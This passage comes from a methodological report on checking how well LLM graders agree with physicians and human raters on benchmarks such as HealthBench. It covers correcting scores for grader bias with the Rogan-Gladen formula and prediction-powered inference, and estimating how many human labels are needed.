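The first three graders have practically the same macro F1, but Gemini's scores are more than 8 points lower than Qwen's on average, a difference macro F1 doesn't show. The last column shows that even the best grader's score for a single conversation was off by 14 points on average, although much of that error cancels out over many conversations.

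All nine configurations agreed with the final labels more closely than the two physicians agreed with each other (0.756). But the physicians' first labels scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the final labels, better than any grader. The first comparison favors the graders, while the second favors the physicians because their labels were the starting point for the final ones. The physicians also reviewed the criteria while marking the answers, so they may have understood the criteria better than an outside panel would.

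### How high agreement can hide a ten-point gap

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MedRealMM*, provide the clearest example of graders that agree with physicians but give different scores. Their benchmark uses real consultations from a Chinese online hospital in which patients uploaded images. A panel of physicians and three graders marked Claude Opus 4.7's answers to 200 cases against 1,797 criteria:

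| Marked by | Score | Agreement with physicians (AC1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Physicians | 59.47% | n/a |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.71% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.03% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | 49.33% | 0.81 |

AC1 measures agreement, as kappa does, but is less affected when one label is much more common than the other. An AC1 of 0.81 is high, but GPT-5's score is ten points below the physicians'.

Both figures can be right because agreement depends on how many verdicts differ, while the score also depends on which way they differ. Suppose an answer has 100 positive criteria of equal value. Physicians mark 60 as met, and the grader marks 50 of those 60 and no others. They agree on 90 of the 100 verdicts, which gives an AC1 of 0.80, but the scores are 60% and 50%. If the grader had instead missed five of the physicians' 60 and credited five others, agreement would still be 90%, but both scores would be 60%.

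The MedRealMM results are close to the first version of this example, which suggests that most of GPT-5's disagreements with the physicians went in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues traced the gap mainly to positive criteria, where GPT-5's AC1 was 0.768, compared with 0.920 on negative criteria. Claude's answers probably contained few of the faults the negative criteria described, and graders can easily agree that a fault is absent. Those easy verdicts raise overall agreement without making the grader better at deciding whether an answer deserves credit.

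The gap could also affect rankings if a grader's strictness depends on how an answer is written. In ClinConsensus, physicians tended to disagree about answers that were broadly plausible but left details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. A strict grader may deny credit to these answers but give it to one that states the details. Stating a warning clearly is partly a matter of content, since patients can miss what an answer only implies, but it is also partly a matter of form, so a model that habitually writes checklists could score higher.

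The physicians' agreement also varied with which model had written the answer. Macro F1 between the two groups ranged from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5's answers to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2's. Different physicians marked different models' answers, so the models may not be the cause. But if some models' answers are harder to mark, a grader validated on one model's answers may be less accurate on another's.

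None of these three tests included GPT-4.1. They show that a grader can agree fairly well with physicians and still be much stricter than they are, but not whether this is true of GPT-4.1.

### Same verdict, different reasons

A grader can also reach the same verdict as a physician for a different reason. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on completeness, the quality that HealthBench's criteria assess most often. Three graders, including GPT-5 Mini, decided whether answers to patients' questions left out important information and explained their decisions.

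One question came from a pregnant woman who wanted to lift weights. The clinician and the grader both rated the answer incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on her abdomen, but the grader's explanation cited a missing list of symptoms and conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, that would make exercise unsafe. A developer who used that explanation to improve the answer would not have addressed the clinician's concern.

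Among the answers that both sides called incomplete, the reasons compared as follows:

| Reasons given | Share |
|---|---:|
| Same main omission | 24.6% |
| Partly overlapping | 45.2% |
| Entirely different | 30.2% |

These percentages are less reliable than they look. GPT-5 Mini compared the reasons, including its own, guided by a few examples the researchers had labelled. The results also combine two datasets. In MedExpert, clinicians had read 540 answers and noted what was missing. For HealthBench, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mark 1,281 reference answers against physicians' criteria and treated its verdicts as the clinicians' view, so this part of the study compares one grader with another. They justify relying on GPT-4.1 with an F1 of 0.79, well above the 0.709 and 0.707 reported elsewhere.

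MedExpert is therefore the better test, and the graders did badly on it. DeLucia and colleagues measured how often a grader scored a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.50, and the best combination of model and prompt reached only 0.56. Clinicians had found 34% of the answers incomplete. With one prompt, GPT-5 Mini flagged about 90% of them, and with another, Llama 3.3 70B flagged none correctly.

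The study also shows that F1 can improve without better judgement. When GPT-5 Mini graded HealthBench answers on a three-point scale, giving it examples and telling it to look for omissions raised its F1 for incomplete answers from 0.54 to 0.67. But its score for telling complete from incomplete answers fell from 0.64 to 0.58. It had mainly become more likely to call answers incomplete, which raised F1 because 77% of them were.

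These graders had a harder task than GPT-4.1 has on HealthBench, because they had to work out what was missing, whereas a HealthBench criterion states what to look for. A stated criterion makes a grader less likely to reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, though it could still give credit because of a related sentence or a confident tone. When a model wrote the criteria for the MedExpert questions, the graders did no better than chance, so splitting the task into criteria doesn't help if the criteria miss what clinicians care about.

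WildBench is closer to the harder task because its grader can consider things outside the checklist. GPT-4o and a person could both give an answer an overall grade of 6 but object to quite different things in it.

### How little we know about GPT-4o on chat tasks

Direct comparisons between GPT-4o's grades and people's grades for individual WildBench answers are hard to find. The benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena doesn't show how closely those grades agree, because it compares whole models and was measured with a different grader.

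The closest evidence comes from other tasks and is not very encouraging. GPT-4o agreed only moderately with people in the MT-Bench and essay-grading studies described earlier, and less on summaries. The blind human ranking by Bhaskar and colleagues did use WildBench prompts, but it compared people's preferences with average scores.

In medicine, *MeditronFO* is a useful comparison for WB-Reward, because its graders also chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. On 576 pairs, Gemma-4-31B's agreement with clinicians had a kappa of 0.583, or 0.715 without ties. A majority vote of three graders agreed with them about as well. But the test included only pairs on which every clinician had agreed. These are presumably the easiest, so agreement on ordinary pairs would probably be lower.

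Agreement also varied with the quality being judged. Gemma's kappa with the clinicians was only 0.311 on which answer was safer, compared with 0.574 to 0.606 on the other four qualities, including clinical soundness and clarity. The clinicians agreed with one another about as little on safety, with a kappa of 0.306. A single figure for overall preference would hide that neither the clinicians nor Gemma reliably judged safety, the quality that matters most.

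### How pooled agreement hides a bias toward form

Pooled agreement does not show which answers a grader gets wrong, so it can hide a preference for long or polished ones.

Suppose physicians mark 100 criteria for short answers and 100 for long ones, and find that 70 are met in each group. Two graders then mark the same criteria:

| Grader | Answers | Wrongly denied | Wrongly granted | Marked as met |
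|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Short | 7 | 12 | 75 |
| A | Long | 7 | 12 | 75 |
| B | Short | 10 | 8 | 68 |
| B | Long | 4 | 16 | 82 |

Both graders wrongly mark 14 criteria as unmet and 24 as met, so they have the same accuracy (0.81), macro F1 (0.76) and kappa (0.53). But Grader A is slightly too lenient with all answers, while Grader B gives long answers a 14-point lead that the physicians don't think they deserve.

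Grader B's bias towards long answers is obvious only from the direction of its errors. It marks two criteria too few as met for short answers and twelve too many for long ones. Its accuracy is 82% for short answers and 80% for long ones, so calculating accuracy separately by length would hardly reveal the bias. Macro F1 falls from 0.79 to 0.73, but that could simply mean that long answers are harder to mark.

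The same can happen with any feature of form. If a grader tends to credit answers with headings but not plain paragraphs, or to credit confident answers more than cautious ones, the pooled figure will mix the two kinds of error. The Japanese results show almost equal macro F1 despite unequal bias, although the difference there was in overall strictness.

GPT-4.1 could therefore have a macro F1 of 0.709 with no bias toward long answers or with a large one. The physicians' labels could help show which is true, because the length and layout of the labelled answers are known. But as with Arena voters and WildBench, the labels would not reveal a preference that physicians and GPT-4.1 share.

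## How to validate a grader and correct its scores

The right check depends on what researchers want to conclude from the scores. If a paper reports that a model meets 62% of HealthBench's criteria, readers may assume that physicians would credit the same share, so the researchers need to know how lenient the grader is overall. If the paper only ranks models, leniency does no harm as long as it is equal for all of them, but the researchers must show that it is.

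Comparing one model before and after training is the hardest case, because the improvement is often only a few points and training can also change the style of the answers, as it did in the experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues.

Nagl applies the same principle to law examinations, where a score is valid only for a use the evidence supports. He concludes that current evidence supports using rubric-based graders for benchmarks and practice feedback, but only as an examiner's assistant when the marks count.

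### Correcting for known error rates

Researchers who know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake can work back from its verdicts to the true rate. The calculation uses four quantities:

- The true rate, θ, is the share of criteria that the answers really meet.
- The observed rate, p, is the share that the grader marks as met.
- Sensitivity is the probability that the grader marks a criterion as met when the answer meets it.
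- Specificity is the probability that the grader marks a criterion as not met when the answer doesn't meet it.

The observed rate combines deserved and undeserved credit:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In the earlier table of 100 criteria, the grader had a sensitivity of 63/70 = 0.90, a specificity of 18/30 = 0.60 and an observed rate of 0.75. The formula corrects that rate to 0.35/0.50 = 0.70, the rate the physicians found.

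The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the answers. The observed gap between two models is their true gap multiplied by J. With the same grader, whose J is 0.50, a model that truly meets 40% of criteria would get an observed rate of 60%. Its true gap to the first model is 30 points, but the observed gap is only 15.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. The raw win rates were biased for all six models they studied, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. They saw the same pattern when GPT-4.1 was the grader. However, the corrected win rates were not very precise, with 95% confidence intervals 18 to 27 percentage points wide when GPT-4.1-mini was the grader.

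### Why each system needs its own error rates

The formula can make a comparison worse if the grader's error rates depend on style. Suppose systems A and B both truly meet 60% of criteria, but A writes plainly and B writes polished answers that more often earn undeserved credit:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|
| True rate | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
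| Observed rate | 62% | 70% |
| Corrected with the pooled specificity of 0.70 | 53% | 67% |
| Corrected with each system's own specificity | 60% | 60% |

The raw verdicts put B 8 points ahead. Pooling the labels from both systems gives a J of 0.60, and dividing the difference by 0.60 increases it to 13 points. Dividing by a pooled J is meant to restore a real difference that the grader has shrunk, but here the grader created the difference, so the division enlarges the error. Removing it requires correcting each system's score with that system's own error rates.

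Fiedler (2026) found this problem in real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions, so their true accuracy was known. The grader, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and judged whether it led to the right choice. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points:

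| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---:|---:|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |

In biology, Gemma was ahead, but the raw verdicts showed it well behind, and correcting them with Qwen's error rates put it even further behind. The 95% interval for the corrected estimate ran from −49 to −19, so a researcher would have been confident in the wrong conclusion that Gemma was behind.

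Correcting with separate error rates removed most of the error, but the interval still ran from −64 to +53, even with about 240 labelled answers per model. The grader's J for Gemma's biology answers was only 0.09, and the formula divides by J, which multiplies the noise about elevenfold. The formula can't give a precise score when the grader barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

The mathematics result shows that pooling two sets of error rates can mislead even when they look similar. J did not differ statistically significantly between the models, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when it had almost none.

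Style can also vary within one system's answers. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's scores and then combining the results. This needs enough labels in every group.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It combines the grader's scores for many answers with human scores for a small random sample:

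corrected score = mean grader score on unlabelled answers − mean of (grader score − human score) on labelled answers

Suppose GPT-4.1 gives a system's unlabelled HealthBench answers a mean score of 0.58. On 100 of the system's answers that physicians have labelled, GPT-4.1's mean score is 0.60, while the physicians' verdicts give 0.52. GPT-4.1 therefore overrates this system by about 0.08, so the corrected score is 0.58 − 0.08 = 0.50.

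This method suits HealthBench better than the error-rate formula, which assumes yes-or-no outcomes. The researcher can compute each answer's full score, including all points and penalties, once from the grader's verdicts and once from the physicians'. The same method works for WildBench if people grade the answers from 1 to 10.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the error-rate formula. Its variance has two parts:

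variance = (variance of grader scores) / n + (variance of grader errors) / m

Here n is the number of unlabelled answers and m the number of labelled ones. With thousands of unlabelled answers, the first part is almost zero, so grading more of them barely improves precision, and only more labels or a more accurate grader will improve it further.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human mean and adds an adjustment:

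corrected score = human mean + λ × (grader mean on unlabelled answers − grader mean on labelled answers)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic estimator, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the grader's scores. The software chooses λ to minimise the variance, so a poor grader gets little weight. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives 0.52 + 0.5 × (0.58 − 0.60) = 0.51.

In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of a 14-point lead was about three times the true lead, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. Because the grader was so weak, the estimate relied mainly on the labelled third of the questions, where Gemma may have done better than on the rest.

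For each system, prediction-powered inference requires labels on a random sample of the answers being scored. OpenAI's published physician labels are for older models' answers, so they can't be used this way to correct a new model's HealthBench score. The error-rate formula can use labels from other answers, but only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the new ones, and a change of style could easily change those rates.

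Researchers ranking many models may use earlier votes to choose which pair to compare next. Most versions of the method don't allow for this, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends it to such cases.

### How many labels a grader saves

The saving depends on r, the correlation between the grader's scores and human scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses this formula for the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a grader:

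effective labels = m / (1 − r² × (1 − m/N))

N is the total number of items and m the number with human labels. With 200 labels among 5,000 items, the formula gives:

| r² | Effective labels |
|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 248 |
| 0.4 | 325 |
| 0.6 | 472 |
| 0.8 | 862 |

Arawjo advises using a grader only if r² is at least about 0.4 and considers one below 0.2 too poor to justify the effort. GPT-4.1 may fall below 0.2 on HealthBench's consensus criteria. If it marks criteria as met about as often as physicians do, its macro F1 of 0.709 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42 with their verdicts, or an r² of about 0.17. Combining its scores with 200 physician labels would then give an estimate only about as precise as one from 240 physician labels alone.

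That estimate is probably pessimistic for the full benchmark, because it is based on agreement with individual physicians, who often disagree with each other, on criteria that tend to require judgement. In the test by Hisada and colleagues, the best graders had a macro F1 of about 0.85 against labels that physicians had agreed on as a group. The same calculation gives an r² of about 0.5 for these graders, which would nearly double the value of each label.

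Arawjo also recommends combining human and model grading only when the human graders agree well with each other, with a kappa above about 0.6. The two physicians in the Japanese study reached 0.51 before discussing their disagreements, and the rough estimate for HealthBench's physicians was 0.38. By that standard, both studies would need clearer criteria before combining human and model grades.

Lee and colleagues asked when the error-rate formula is more precise than averaging the same number of human labels. Their result implies that if a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for the formula to be more precise. None of seven graders met the condition on Chatbot Arena, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, so whether the formula is more precise depends on the task as well as the grader.

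### Why high agreement is not enough

Many papers report good agreement between a grader and people on a small sample, then run ordinary statistical tests on the grader's raw scores. Arawjo's simulations show that this can produce many false findings. For numerical scores, false findings were most common when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher kappa reduced the risk, but a grader with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce a false finding about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

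Noise probably explains this counterintuitive result. Random variation in an erratic grader's scores masks its bias, while a consistent grader's scores vary so little that a statistical test will detect even a slight bias.

Arawjo also gives an example in which six models, including GPT-4o-mini, scored 860 real essays on four topics. Their average score agreed with trained human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66. Tests on the models' raw scores found highly significant differences between topics, but the human scores showed none. The models had slightly overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another. Prediction-powered inference, using 30 human-labelled essays per topic, removed the false finding.

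A grader can also miss a real improvement, which is just as serious for a developer. In a simulated example by Arawjo, new rules for plain, concise prose raised the true quality of a writing assistant's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25. The simulated grader rewarded length and scored the new version 0.08 points lower, although its agreement with human scores was 0.83. A correction based on 15 labelled pairs changed the estimate to a gain of 1.43 points. Arawjo designed the bias to cancel the gain, so the example shows only that such an error is possible.

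### Tests for replacing a human annotator

Another way to validate a grader is to ask whether it could replace one person on a panel. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test for this and applies it to six models on ten datasets. The models could sometimes replace a person, and closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones.

That test requires the same people to label every item, but each physician in HealthBench's meta-evaluation labelled only some of the cases. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement by repeatedly drawing a panel of human labels for each item, replacing one label with the grader's and measuring agreement within the panel. The grader passes if the mixed panels agree about as well as the all-human ones. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in roughly half of the settings, and whether they passed depended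 mainly on the task.

Passing this test doesn't justify using the grader alone. When a model replaces one member of a panel, the other members still limit its influence, but a benchmark usually has no other graders. The earlier example of two graders with identical overall agreement also applies here, since a grader could pass the test and still favour long answers.

Both tests are harder to interpret when more than one verdict is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) finds that common validation methods can select a grader that performs 34% worse than the one selected by the paper's own method, because those common methods don't allow for several correct ratings. Nagl found no test of how legal graders treat defensible alternative solutions, although German examination law protects such answers from being marked wrong.

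A simple remedy is to let physicians label a criterion as "either verdict is defensible". Suppose they find that an answer clearly meets 50 of 100 criteria, clearly fails 30, and that either verdict is defensible on the other 20. Any total from 50 to 70 is then defensible. But a grader that credits 15 of the disputed criteria when the answer is polished and only 5 when it is plain creates a 10-point gap, even though every verdict is defensible. Researchers should therefore keep the disputed criteria and compare how often the grader credits them in each style.

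### A validation procedure

These steps are for a comparison of two systems on HealthBench, but most of them apply equally to WildBench.

1. Fix the claim, the dated version of the grader, the prompt, the settings and the analysis. Use other answers to improve the prompt, because tuning it on the labelled sample makes the grader look better than it is. Gumus set aside 52 answers before any physician had graded them and fixed in advance the rule for choosing the main grader.

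2. Draw a random sample of conversations and label both systems' answers to each. To cover differences in style, group the conversations by how much the two answers differ in length and layout, sample at random within each group, and weight the results by the size of the group.

3. Ask at least two qualified people to label each answer without knowing which system wrote it or what the grader decided. Nagl notes that human markers are drawn towards a grade they have already seen. Keep their separate labels as well as the final one, since these show how much people disagree.

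4. Grade the labelled answers twice with the same settings to measure repeat noise.

5. Rewrite some answers in the other system's style, check that the advice is unchanged and grade them again. If B's lead disappears when its answers lose their headings and bold text, the lead came from form.

6. Grade everything with a second model from another family. If the two graders disagree about which system is better, the human labels can help decide between them. If they agree, they may still share a bias.

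7. Report the raw scores, the scores corrected with human labels and any length-adjusted scores, along with the average length of the answers. The last two serve different purposes, since one estimates what people would have scored and the other also penalises length. Give sensitivity and specificity for each system, and state how many people labelled the answers and how the researchers chose the sample.

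8. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole conversations. Each time, draw conversations at random with replacement, keep both answers and all their criteria together, and recalculate the corrected difference. Do this separately for the labelled and unlabelled sets. Treating each criterion as independent would make the interval too narrow, because one misunderstanding can affect several verdicts on the same answer.

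Human labels remain useful when a grader is no longer available. Fiedler points out that researchers can run a new grader on the labelled answers and estimate its errors without relabelling them. This is a good reason for benchmarks that depend on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 to save the answers and labels as well as the scores.

### How many answers to label

The number of conversations depends on how much the grader's errors vary. For each labelled conversation, take the grader's gap between the two systems and subtract the physicians' gap. If s is the standard deviation of this figure, a 95% interval of plus or minus h points needs about:

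m = (1.96 × s / h)²

Hisada and colleagues' results suggest a realistic value for s. Their most accurate grader was off by an average of 14 points per conversation, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17. If its errors on the two systems' answers are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is about 25:

| Precision of the corrected gap | Labelled conversations |
|---|---:|
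| ±10 points | 24 |
| ±5 points | 96 |
| ±3 points | 267 |
| ±2 points | 600 |
| ±1 point | 2,401 |

With 12 criteria per answer, a precision of 5 points requires about 2,300 verdicts from each physician. Most teams therefore can't confirm a lead of 1 or 2 points on HealthBench with human labels. The number of verdicts needed falls by half if the grader's errors on the two answers are correlated at 0.5, as they might be when it misreads a criterion the same way both times. A pilot of about 30 conversations will give a better estimate of s.

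To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between specificities of 0.80 and 0.60 in the earlier example, you need about 80 unmet criteria per system. If answers fail 40% of criteria, that means labelling 200 criteria per system. Criteria for the same answer are related, so 400 would be safer, or about 40 answers with ten criteria each.

Researchers can sometimes use fewer human labels by choosing carefully which items to label. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) compares an old and a new version of a model and collects human labels only where the two disagree. A grader can help choose which disagreements to check, as long as every disagreement has some chance of being selected. A bad grader then wastes labels but can't invalidate the result.

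The method saves the most work when the two versions often give the same short answer. Two pieces of medical advice almost always differ, and they may not be equally good even when GPT-4.1 gives them the same verdicts. A researcher could still label more of the conversations where GPT-4.1's verdicts differ, but would need to include some where they match and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

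### A minimum for small teams

A team with one clinician and a small budget can still do a useful check. It should label both systems' answers to 30 randomly chosen conversations, which is about 720 verdicts. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per system, and his software does not calculate a correction with fewer than 15. The team should also grade 100 answers twice, restyle and regrade the same 100, and run a second grader on everything. These extra steps need little human work, apart from checking that the restyled answers keep their meaning.

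Thirty conversations give a precision of about 9 points, which is enough to detect a large bias but not to confirm a small improvement. An ordinary t-interval on the 30 differences is safer than resampling, because Arawjo found that common resampling methods give intervals that are too narrow in small samples.

Even if the grader matches the clinician on 30 out of 30 independent verdicts, its true error rate could be almost 10%. Without any human labels, the team can report which system GPT-4.1 scored higher, but it has no direct evidence that physicians would agree.
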